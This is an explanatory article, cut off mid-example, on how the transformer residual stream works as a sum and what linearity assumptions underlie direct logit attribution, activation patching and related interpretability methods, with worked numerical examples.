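# The residual stream and linearity: what direct logit attribution and activation patching assume about transformers

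## How transformer layers share the residual stream

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes a piece of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and computes a score for every token that could come next. It does this with a stack of layers, often several dozen, which share one list of numbers at each position in the text. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it, rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each part of the model contributed to the model's output. Whether that question has a definite answer depends on what the model does with the sum afterwards, particularly whether those later steps are linear.

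Some vocabulary first. A vector is a list of numbers, and two vectors of the same length add entry by entry. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and totals the results; it is large when the vectors point in similar directions. A linear map, which a table of weights called a matrix specifies, turns one vector into another by taking its dot product with each row of the table. What makes a function f linear is that

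f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

and, likewise, that doubling the input doubles the output. If the input to a linear function is a sum of a hundred vectors, the output splits into a hundred terms, one for each vector, with nothing left over. Squaring is a simple function that fails the test. The square of 2 + 3 is 25, while the separate squares come to 4 + 9 = 13, and the missing 12 comes from the two numbers jointly. No rule of arithmetic assigns it to either.

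### One token through the model

The prompt "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". We assume that each word is one token. The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. They therefore predict the next word from the last position, "cabinet".

The model begins by looking up "cabinet" in its embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This vector is the first state of the residual stream at that position. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Older models also add a vector that encodes the position in the text. Most recent models instead use rotary embeddings, which act inside the attention mechanism and add no position vector to the stream (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026, *Locate, Steer, and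 Improve*).

Next comes the first layer's attention block. It takes a normalised copy of the stream (the formula follows below) and passes it to several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from every position up to and including it. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, is a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. In the example, a head at "cabinet" might give most of its weight to "keys". The head then takes the weighted average of the normalised streams at those positions and passes it through two more matrices, value (V) and output (O):

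head output = O V (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the normalised stream vectors at positions 1 to n, and a₁ to aₙ are the attention weights. Standard code stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, which makes the heads look less separate than they are. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the result equals the sum of independent head outputs.

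The layer's second block is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which treats each position on its own. It too starts from a normalised copy of the stream, which by now includes what the heads have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard form:

MLP output = W₂ g(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ maps the vector x to a longer vector, typically with four times as many entries as x. The entries of this longer vector are the neurons. The activation function g then acts on each neuron separately. The original transformer used ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. W₂ maps the result back to the width of the stream, and b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets. If a head has copied the information that the subject is plural from "keys", this layer is where the model can start to use it.

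One complete layer therefore changes the stream as follows:

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention output(l) + MLP output(l)

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which amounts to taking a dot product with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, the raw scores for "are", "is" and every other candidate. A softmax then converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total of these exponentials. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This logit difference is a convenient measure of how probable the model makes "are" relative to "is", since it requires no softmax.

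### The stream as a sum and as a channel

Applying the update rule over and over, from the first layer to the last, gives the final stream in one line:

x(final) = embedding + all attention head outputs + all MLP outputs

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much interpretability research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Apart from fixed offsets, its final residual stream at any position is exactly the sum of 157 vectors (144 from heads, 12 from MLP layers, and the embedding). Each vector may result from a long and highly nonlinear computation, but the model combines the finished vectors only by adding them.

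Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. A head in layer 3 can affect an MLP in layer 9 only by changing the stream, either directly or through components in between. Heads also move information between positions this way, for example by reading from the stream at "keys" and writing to the stream at "cabinet". *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the stream is the only channel between components in a standard transformer. Earlier work often called the stream's vectors "embeddings". Elhage and colleagues disliked the term partly because it suggests that each vector is about the token at its own position. They believe the stream often holds information about other tokens, as it would if the vector at "cabinet" recorded that "keys" is plural.

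A single attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to parts of the residual stream that do not overlap. But one MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all the layers share those dimensions. A component that reads the stream gets only the sum of what has been written to it, and nothing in the vector marks which component wrote which part.

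The additive design is older than the transformer. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) built image classifiers from blocks of the form y = F(x) + x, so each block had only to learn a correction to its input, but those networks also applied a nonlinear function after each addition. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that the final state is a plain sum of all the blocks' outputs only if nothing except addition happens on the main path. If each block also multiplies the main path by some number λ, every early term is multiplied by all the later λs. They wanted to make networks easier to train, and keeping the main path purely additive also gave the best results. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a 110-layer network with the original design had an error rate of 6.61 per cent. Halving both the main path and the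 added term at every block raised the rate to 12.35 per cent, while moving the nonlinear functions off the main path lowered it to 6.37 per cent.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that early transformers normalised the output of each block, whereas modern ones normalise the input. In the early design, every layer rescaled everything that earlier layers had written to the residual stream. The modern design, known as pre-norm, normalises only the copy that a component reads and leaves the sum in the stream unchanged.

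Most newer variations on the architecture also leave the sum intact. Barez and colleagues mention grouped-query attention, gated MLPs and mixture-of-experts layers, which change how a component computes its output but not what happens to the output afterwards. Hyper-connections do change what happens afterwards. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, describes four parallel streams in place of one, with learned, token-dependent mappings that mix the streams at each layer. A component's output then passes through every later mixing step, much as He and colleagues' early terms were multiplied by every later λ, except that the mixing factors vary with the input. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to such models. What follows covers only the single-stream, pre-norm design.

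### What normalisation does

Components read the stream after normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a range that makes training stable. The older form is LayerNorm. For a stream vector z,

LayerNorm(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ) / σ + β

where μ is the average of z's entries, σ is their standard deviation (the square root of the average of (zᵢ − μ)²), γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the average was dispensable and proposed a simpler form:

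RMSNorm(z) = γ ⊙ z / RMS(z)

where RMS(z) is the square root of the average of zᵢ². In their experiments it performed about as well and cut running time by between 7 and 64 per cent, depending on the model. Llama 2 is one of the language models that adopted it.

Of the steps in these formulas, only the division is a serious obstacle to linearity. Subtracting the average is linear, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Multiplying by γ is also linear, because γ is the same for every input. Adding β contributes a fixed offset, which makes the whole "affine" (linear plus a constant) and causes little trouble. Ferrando and colleagues show how to merge these three steps into the weights of the next matrix, so an analyst doesn't have to treat them separately. The division by σ or RMS(z) is not linear because the divisor, the normalisation scale, depends on z. In Zhang and Sennrich's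 formula, doubling z also doubles RMS(z), so the output stays the same, whereas the output of a linear function would double.

Normalising two vectors separately and adding the results can give a different answer from normalising their sum. Suppose RMSNorm has every entry of γ equal to 1, and one component wrote (1, 1) while another wrote (1, −1). Each vector has a root mean square of 1, so normalising them separately and adding gives (2, 0). But the model normalises the sum, (2, 0), which has a root mean square of √2, so the output is about (1.41, 0).

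The standard workaround is to divide each part by the scale of the whole vector in the actual run. In the example, the parts become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which add up to the right answer. With the scale frozen in this way, normalisation is linear (up to the offset), and the division into parts is exact for that run. But it does not show what would have happened without the second component, because the scale would then have been 1 and the first component's share would have been (1, 1) instead of (0.71, 0.71).

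This is easy to overlook because the literature tends to leave normalisation out of its equations. Zhang and colleagues say they omit it for simplicity. Barez and colleagues also omit it, on the grounds that for a fixed input LayerNorm is "well approximated" by an affine map with a rescaling factor. This seems to misplace the approximation, since the map is exact for the input on which the scale was measured and becomes inexact only when the input changes. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and calls the final normalisation and unembedding together a "linear readout", although only the unembedding is linear without freezing the scale.

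### Which steps are linear

| Step | Linear? |
|---|---|
| Adding a component's output to the stream | Yes |
| The matrices that read from the stream (query, key, value, MLP input) | Yes, acting on the normalised copy |
| The matrices that write to the stream (head output, MLP output) | Yes |
| The unembedding | Yes |
| Subtracting the average and multiplying by γ | Yes |
| Dividing by the normalisation scale | No, unless the scale is frozen |
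| Computing the attention pattern | No, but a head's output is linear once the pattern is fixed |
| The MLP activation function | No |
| The final softmax | No, but analyses of logits stop before it |

Attention is only partly linear. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which we run the model once, record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns held in place. In a model made only of attention layers, and with normalisation set aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the recorded patterns fix where each head takes its information from and the head then moves that information by fixed matrices. This linearity is the basis for tracing separate paths through a model. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in their lecture notes *Formulation*, describe everything in attention as linear apart from the softmax, but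 the attention scores are not linear in the stream either. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, both computed from the stream, so doubling both quadruples the score. Fixing the pattern removes both nonlinearities.

Elhage and colleagues write that the activation function kept them from extending their linear analysis of attention to MLP layers, so their main results concern models without MLPs. The map from neurons back to the stream is linear, so it is easy to say what an active neuron writes. It is harder to say how much of its activity is due to each earlier component. Suppose two components each raise a ReLU neuron's input by 1 and the fixed offset is −1.5. Neither activates the neuron alone, but together they produce an output of 0.5, and there is no natural way to divide that output between them.

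### Three methods

Researchers use this structure in three main ways, which rely on linearity to different degrees. Direct logit attribution multiplies each component's output by the unembedding, with the final normalization scale held fixed, to find how much that output contributed to a logit without passing through later components. It assumes linearity only in the last steps of the model. Activation patching measures how an activation affects the output. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the activation with its value from a matched prompt, such as "The key to the cabinet", and lets the model recompute everything after that point. The result doesn't depend on any step being linear, because the model recomputes the nonlinear steps too, but each activation needs a separate run. Attribution patching needs less computation because it estimates the effects of many such patches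 instead of running them. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in that activation. The estimate is reliable only if that rate stays roughly constant between the original and replacement values.

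## What the algebra of addition proves

Some facts about a transformer follow from its design alone. Elhage and colleagues derived them in 2021 for small models without MLPs, biases or normalisation. The results are exact for those models but cover only some parts of the computation in a full transformer.

### Heads and virtual weights

That a layer's heads write independently takes one line to prove. With two stacked results r₁ and r₂, and an output matrix cut into a left half W₁ and a right half W₂, the definition of matrix multiplication gives

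[W₁ W₂] [r₁ ; r₂] = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂

and the same goes for any number of heads. Each head therefore has an output of its own, which it would write even if the other heads in its layer did not exist. Heads in later layers are a different matter, because they read what earlier heads wrote.

How much they read is also partly a matter of algebra. Suppose an early component adds W_out r to the stream, where r is its internal result, and a later component reads the stream with a matrix W_in. Leaving normalisation aside, the later component receives

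W_in (W_out r + everything else) = (W_in W_out) r + W_in (everything else)

Elhage and colleagues call the product W_in W_out the "virtual weights" between the two components. These weights connect the components directly, even when dozens of layers lie between them. An analyst can compute them from the trained weights without any prompt. If one component writes only along (1, 0, 1) and another reads only along (2, 5, −2), the product is 2 − 2 = 0, so the second cannot receive anything directly from the first.

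A large product is weaker evidence than a zero product because the early component may be inactive on real text, or a component in between may erase what it wrote. Normalisation is a smaller complication. It divides everything the later component reads at a position by the same scale, which preserves the relative contributions of earlier components there, but the strength of the connection varies from token to token.

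### Where a head attends and what it moves

A head has four matrices (query Q, key K, value V and output O), but they act only in pairs. Apart from a constant, the score with which position i attends to position j is

(Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ

where ᵀ marks a transpose, which swaps rows and columns. Q and K thus affect the head only through the single matrix QᵀK, the query-key circuit. V and O likewise matter only through the product OV, the output-value circuit. The query-key circuit sets where the head attends. The output-value circuit sets what it takes from there and what it writes. In "The keys to the cabinet", the first could send attention from "cabinet" back to "keys", while the second determines whether the head copies the fact that the noun is plural, the noun itself or something else. Rotary embeddings complicate this slightly: they insert a rotation between Q and K that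 depends on the distance between the two positions, so a head has one query-key matrix for each distance.

In a model with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues multiplied both circuits out to the level of tokens. This gives each head two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. Together the tables hold rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, raise the score of C". But the head stores each rule in two halves, one linking A to B and the other linking A to C, so it can't represent every combination. A head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such unwanted rules in the weights of their trained models.

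Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models with no MLPs or normalisation that were small enough to analyse exactly. Each input lists two names and repeats one of them, and the model has to produce the other. After "John Mary John", for example, the answer is "Mary". A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about one half. With two heads it solved all 60 possible inputs. Adhikari split the final stream into the two heads' outputs and found that the first lay mainly along the sum of the two names' vectors, and the second along the right name minus the wrong one. Adding them roughly cancels the wrong name, since (right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right. The second head also wrote somewhat along the sum. The model handled six names and had eight dimensions, so it illustrates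 the algebra better than it does language models. By comparison, GPT-2 small solves the natural-language version with a circuit of 26 heads.

### Counting paths

Once we hold the attention patterns fixed, an attention layer is a linear map on the stream vectors of all positions together. Call the first layer I + A, where I passes the stream on unchanged and A is what the heads add. The second layer is I + B. Running one after the other means multiplying them:

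(I + B)(I + A) = I + A + B + BA

Each term, placed between the embedding and the unembedding, is a separate contribution to the logits. The term I carries the embedding straight to the output. It depends only on the current token, so it can only encode which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). A and B each pass through one layer's heads and skip the other's. BA is the contribution from second-layer heads acting on what first-layer heads wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting path expansion.

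If each layer has 12 heads, A and B are each a sum of 12 terms. The expansion then has 1 direct path, 24 paths through one head and 12 × 12 = 144 through two, for a total of 169. This is 13², because a path has 13 options at each layer, since it can go through any one of the 12 heads or skip them all. Twelve such layers give 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³ paths.

Yet the final stream of that twelve-layer model is a sum of only 145 vectors, the embedding and 144 head outputs. Both counts are right because the shorter sum treats each head's output as one vector, while the expansion splits that vector by the source of the head's input. Over three quarters of the 23 trillion paths run through eleven or twelve heads, but the count doesn't measure how much any path contributes.

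Two heads joined in a BA term behave like one additional head, with its own attention pattern (the product of the two patterns) and its own output-value matrix. For example, two heads that each attend one token back together reach two tokens back. To test whether these "virtual attention heads" mattered, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model several times with its attention patterns fixed. In the first run, they saved each head's output but added zeros to the stream, which left only the direct path. In each later run, they added the outputs saved from the previous run instead of the new ones, so the second run included paths through one head and the third included paths through two. The difference in loss (prediction error) between consecutive runs measures the effect of the paths that the later run added. Paths through two heads made little difference. Elhage and colleagues speculated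 that such paths matter more in larger models, which have far more of them.

### Where expansion stops

Fixing the attention patterns leaves out heads' effects on each other's patterns, which were the most interesting part of the two-layer model. Some of its second-layer heads were induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, an induction head at the second "Mr" attends to "Dursley" and raises that token's score. It finds the right position because a first-layer head has written, at each position, which token came just before. The key at "Dursley" therefore contains "preceded by Mr", and the query at the second "Mr" matches it. The same heads also worked on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help.

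Here the first-layer head influences the second-layer head through the key. None of the 169 paths includes that influence, because BA covers only what one head passes to another through the value. The path terms alone would therefore show that the induction head copies "Dursley", but not why it attends to that token.

A second-layer attention score is a product of two stream vectors, each a sum of 13 parts (the embedding and 12 head outputs), so it splits exactly into 169 terms. The attention weights do not split this way, because softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by a total over all positions.

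Elhage and colleagues also used the weights to estimate which heads read from which, by comparing the size of each matrix product with the sizes of its factors. Their original diagram showed the induction heads relying on one first-layer head and most other heads operating independently. In 2023 they reported a bug in their code, which had reordered the matrices, a shortcut that is valid for eigenvalues but not for their measure of size. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction doesn't change the algebra, but the heads in that model interact more than they first described.

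The expansion stops at MLP layers, because paths can run up to the activation function and start again after it, but can't run through it. This gap is serious because MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues estimated that their approach could explain less than the remaining third, because many heads work together with MLPs. They also warned that normalisation makes it hard to compare paths through different sets of layers, because each path is multiplied by a different product of scales.

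One response, in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), is to hold neuron activities as well as attention patterns at their recorded values, and then trace credit for a logit back to the embeddings. At each neuron, the method divides the credit among earlier components in proportion to what each added to the neuron's input. This rule is a choice that the algebra does not determine, as the earlier example of a ReLU neuron that fires only when two inputs arrive together shows. The method's scores for how strongly components interact predicted the damage from cutting the corresponding connections, with rank correlations within a layer between 0.72 and 0.96 across models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But on a version of the names task, components in the first layer received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task.

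### Do single coordinates mean anything?

Since components read from and write to the stream through matrices, its coordinates are largely arbitrary. If we multiply the embedding and every write matrix by any rotation R, and undo the rotation in every read matrix and the unembedding, the vectors in the stream change, but each component receives the same input as before. The model therefore computes the same function. So the architecture gives no reason to expect the 300th entry of the stream to represent anything. Interpretability researchers say that the stream has no "privileged basis".

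Without normalisation, R could be any invertible matrix. Dividing by the root mean square restricts R to rotations and reflections, which preserve a vector's length. LayerNorm also subtracts the average, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). R must therefore leave that direction in place, but it can still rotate or reflect the directions at right angles to it. The learned factors γ also treat coordinates separately, but they can be merged into the next matrix, so they don't restrict R further.

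Trained models nevertheless favour some coordinates. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few entries of the stream are up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They measured the effect by kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of a stream vector should have a kurtosis near 3, but the measured values were far higher.

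They then ruled out possible causes of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike left the outliers in place. Randomly rotating that trained model barely changed its loss, so the model did not depend on its favoured coordinates. They also trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every layer. These learned as well as the original, and the outliers disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates that the layers used internally. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the standard training algorithm, though they did not claim to have proved it. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so it treats the coordinates in which the weights are stored differently from other directions.

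Later work gives more evidence that Adam causes a privileged basis. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't give each parameter its own step size. If we rotate a network's parameters, train it and undo the rotation, gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained GPT-2-style models with several algorithms. Adam produced a kurtosis of 140, and gradient descent about 3. The gradient-descent model also learned worst, so it might simply not have got far enough to develop outliers. But Kaul and colleagues also built a variant of Adam that works in rotated coordinates, and it removed the outliers without making the model worse.

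They suspect that the outlier coordinates don't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) reports that these coordinates help predict common tokens. The two findings are compatible, because a model could use a quirk that its training algorithm created. Neither conflicts with the rotation argument, which shows that many sets of weights compute the same function, but not which of them training will find.

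### Limited room

The stream's shortage of dimensions grows with the number of layers. Elhage and colleagues give the example of layer 25 in a 50-layer model. With four neurons per stream dimension in each MLP, the 25 layers before that point have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the layers after it have about as many. A linear map from that many neurons to so few dimensions must send some different patterns of activity to the same stream vector. The algebra cannot determine whether those patterns ever occur on real text.

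A stream with d dimensions also has room for at most d directions at right angles to each other. Any further direction overlaps with some of those, so reading along one picks up part of another. For example, three unit vectors spaced evenly in a plane have pairwise dot products of −1/2. If only one is active at a time, the overlap does little harm, because reading along each direction gives 1 for the active one and −1/2 for the other two, and a threshold can remove the negative values. If all three are equally active, they sum to zero.

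Superposition is the hypothesis that models use this overlap to represent more features than they have dimensions, relying on most features being absent most of the time. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues offered it as a guess at why MLP neurons are so hard to interpret. By February 2023 a follow-up, *Toy Models of Superposition*, had demonstrated it in toy models. The shortage of dimensions makes superposition plausible in large models too, but doesn't prove it, because a model might not keep most of what its neurons compute.

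### Addition does not make concepts into directions

Superposition concerns directions, but the fact that the stream is a sum does not prove that it stores each concept as a direction. That further claim is the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, there would be a direction for "plural", and a vector would carry more of it the more strongly the model represented the subject as plural.

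The architecture does not guarantee that a concept has its own direction in the residual stream. Suppose one component writes (1, 0) or (−1, 0), another writes (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the subject is plural when the two signs agree. The outputs add as usual, so their sum is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for a plural subject and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for a singular one. But any linear readout that is positive for one plural vector is negative for the other, so no direction represents "plural". Two ReLU neurons can still recover it. If the sum is (x, y), one neuron computes ReLU(x + y) and the other computes ReLU(−x − y), and their outputs total 2 for plural and 0 for singular.

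The architecture somewhat favors storing concepts as directions. Every component begins with a linear read, so an attention head can use a concept with its own direction immediately, whereas an MLP must first decode the sign code above. Whether trained models store most concepts this way is an empirical question. Splitting a logit among whole component outputs requires only that the outputs add. An experiment that changes one direction and interprets the result as a change to one concept also depends on the hypothesis that models store concepts as directions.

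### Designs that change the sum

The additive decomposition does not apply in the same way to every transformer. Some designs normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream, instead of normalising the sum as early transformers did. The final stream is still a plain sum of the normalised layer outputs, but the heads in a layer share a normalisation scale, so a single head's contribution is exact only if that scale is frozen, as with the final normalisation.

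Hyper-connections, the design with several parallel streams used in *Motif 3*, need a longer answer. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, write the update as

x(l+1) = H_res x(l) + H_postᵀ F(H_pre x(l))

Here x(l) is a stack of streams, usually four, and F is an attention or MLP layer. H_pre combines the streams into one input, H_post distributes the output among them, and H_res mixes the streams with each other. Applying the rule repeatedly still gives a sum with one term for each component, each multiplied by all the later mixing matrices. Because the mixing varies with the input, the sum is linear in the component outputs only if we hold the mixing matrices fixed, as we do with attention patterns. Without constraints, the product of these matrices can grow very large. Xie and colleagues measured amplification of up to about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters.

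The remedy is to force the entries of H_res to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one, which happens to restore part of the old structure. Because the columns sum to one, mixing moves content between streams without changing their total. That total then behaves like an ordinary residual stream, to which each component's output is added with a single weight. But each component reads its own weighted combination of the streams rather than the total, so virtual weights between two components still depend on the mixing.

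How much this matters in practice depends on how much the streams mix. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) reports earlier research finding that the streams often learn to mix very little and that interpretable features gather in one dominant stream. *Ablate and Rescue* treats mixing the way analysts treat normalisation, recording the mixing matrices on a normal run and freezing them before removing streams from a 781-million-parameter model. After streams 1 and 3 were both removed, restoring stream 3 reversed 82 per cent of the change in the model's predictions on average, and restoring stream 1 reversed 67 per cent.

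A third family of designs drops the equal-weight sum. In a pre-norm model the stream grows as layers add to it, so each layer's share of it shrinks, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, propose letting each layer choose how much of every earlier output to read. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula:

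input to layer l = α₀ × embedding + α₁ × output of layer 1 + … + αₗ₋₁ × output of layer l − 1

The weights come from a softmax over the earlier outputs and differ from layer to layer. With the weights frozen, each layer's input is again a linear function of the earlier outputs, so virtual weights and path expansion still apply, with an extra factor α on each connection. But there is no longer a single shared stream, so a researcher cannot replace one vector "after layer 10" that all later layers read. Changing one output also changes its own weight and, through the softmax, the weights of all the others.

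A more efficient version preserves more of the ordinary addition. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that sums the outputs within each group of four transformer blocks in the ordinary way. Later layers then weight each group as a whole. Two components in the same completed group therefore reach any given later layer with the same weight, so an analyst needs the learned weights only to compare components from different groups.

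## Direct logit attribution: the calculation and its error

The final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, and the model converts it to logits using only the final normalisation and the unembedding. Direct logit attribution (DLA) carries the sum through both operations, which gives each component one number for each logit. The calculation takes a few lines of algebra and a single run of the model. Interpreting the numbers is harder, because the normalisation scale depends on all the components together.

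### From the sum to one number per component

Call the final stream at the last position r, and write it as c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where each c is one component's output. Apart from the division by the scale s(r), we can merge the final normalisation into the unembedding, which leaves a single direction w for each token. To get w, multiply the token's unembedding vector u by γ entry by entry and then subtract the average of the resulting entries (RMSNorm needs no subtraction). The logit is then

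logit = w · r / s(r) + constant

where the constant is u · β, which does not depend on the prompt. Replacing r by its sum gives

logit − constant = w · c₁ / s(r) + w · c₂ / s(r) + … + w · cₙ / s(r)

and each term is the direct logit attribution of one component:

DLA(c) = w · c / s(r)

The terms add up to the logit exactly (apart from the constant, which we can ignore from here on).

A few recent models, such as Google's Gemma 4 models, also apply a "softcap" to each logit. Gemma 4 replaces each logit z with 30 tanh(z/30), which flattens out near ±30. Because the softcap is not linear, DLA can divide only the logit before the cap. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) leaves both Gemma 4 models out of one comparison for this reason.

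### Why analysts compare two tokens

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. A component that raises every logit by 5 therefore has a DLA of 5 for "are", even though it doesn't change the model's predictions. To avoid this, analysts usually attribute a logit difference. They take w to be the direction for "are" minus the direction for "is", so any amount a component adds equally to both logits cancels.

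A logit difference, however, covers only one comparison. A component that raises "are" and "is" equally above all other words scores zero, even though it narrows the choice to two verbs. The first head in Adhikari's small model, which wrote mainly along the sum of the two names, is roughly of this kind. He, Shen and colleagues also use broader contrasts, such as one token against the average of the whole vocabulary, or the average of one group of words against that of another. A shift common to all logits cancels in these contrasts too, because the weights on the tokens sum to zero.

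### Dividing further

DLA can go below the level of whole components wherever a component's output is itself a sum. With its attention pattern fixed, a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so its score splits into one number per position:

contribution of position j through the head = aⱼ × w · (O V xⱼ) / s(r)

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply direct logit attribution to prompts in which a system instruction ("answer in English") conflicts with a user's instruction ("answer in French"). Models should follow the system instruction but often do not. For each head, they add up how much the tokens in each instruction contribute to the logit of the model's most likely next token. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more, they scale up the value vectors of the system instruction and scale down the user's.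 On one set of simple prompts, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system instruction 6.8 per cent of the time before the change and 83.5 per cent after.

This shows that DLA can help identify useful places to intervene, but it is only indirect evidence that the individual scores are accurate. Zeng and colleagues' derivation also ignores normalisation. Omitting the final scale matters little here because it divides both sides of each comparison equally, but omitting γ could matter more because γ weights some coordinates more heavily than others.

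An MLP layer's output is a sum over neurons, each contributing its activity times a fixed output vector, so DLA can also score single neurons. He, Shen and colleagues instead split each token's unembedding vector into a combination of learned directions, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme. Their results show that a small DLA score can be the sum of large contributions that mostly cancel. For the prompt "The source has not been checked yet. The appropriate next action is to", they take the score for "verify" minus the score for "assume" in Qwen3.5-2B. Ordinary DLA gives the last layer +0.7. Directions related to verification and checking contribute +3.5 to that layer's score, and other directions, including some for "assume" and similar verbs, offset most of it.

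### What happens when a component is removed

It is tempting to read DLA as the amount by which the logit would fall if the component had written nothing. That quantity is the direct effect, and it requires a different calculation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compute it by subtracting c from the final stream and normalising again:

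direct effect(c) = w · r / s(r) − w · (r − c) / s(r − c)

DLA makes the same subtraction but keeps the old scale:

DLA(c) = w · r / s(r) − w · (r − c) / s(r)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the error of DLA as an estimate of the direct effect:

direct effect − DLA = w · (r − c) × [1/s(r) − 1/s(r − c)]

The first factor, w · (r − c), involves every component except c. The bracket is the change in the reciprocal of the scale. Removing c therefore takes c's own term out of the logit and rescales the terms of all the other components. DLA measures only the first effect.

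Suppose "are" leads "is" by 4 and a head has a DLA of 0.1, so the other components account for 3.9. If removing the head lowers the scale by 5 per cent, their contribution grows to 3.9 / 0.95, or about 4.1. The lead rises without the head, so the head's direct effect is about −0.1 and its DLA has the wrong sign. Components with a small DLA are the most exposed to this error, because the size of the error depends on how much the rest of the stream contributes.

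The change in scale depends on the component's size and direction. If we measure the scale by the length of the vector, a component one tenth as long as the rest of the stream increases the scale by about 0.5 per cent when it is at right angles to the rest, and by 10 per cent when it points the same way. The error is zero if the scale stays the same or if the other components combined contribute equally to both tokens' logits.

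For single logits in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues put the average error at roughly half the size of the direct effect. The DLA scores can still have a nearly perfect sum. In the "verify" example, they add up to 0.04 more than the true difference of 4.31, which is about 1 per cent. Algebraically, there should be no discrepancy, so this one presumably comes from limited numerical precision. But this comparison tests only whether the parts add up to the whole, not what would happen if one of them were missing.

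### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. The scale here is the length of the vector, and the average is not subtracted. One component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), so the final stream is r = (3, 4), which has length 5. The token's direction is w = (1, 0), so the logit is 3/5 = 0.6.

DLA divides each component's dot product with w by 5. The first component gets 3/5 = 0.6 and the second gets 0, because it is at right angles to w.

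Removing only the first component leaves the stream at (0, 4) and the logit at 0, so the first component's direct effect is 0.6. Removing only the second leaves the stream at (3, 0), which has length 3, so the logit is 3/3 = 1 and the second component's direct effect is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The second component adds nothing in the direction that the logit depends on, but it lengthens the stream, which shrinks the first component's contribution. The error formula gives the same result, 3 × (1/5 − 1/3) = −0.4.

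A third option is to multiply each component by the gradient, which lists how fast the logit changes as each entry of r changes. For this scale the gradient is

w / |r| − (w · r) r / |r|³ = (0.128, −0.096)

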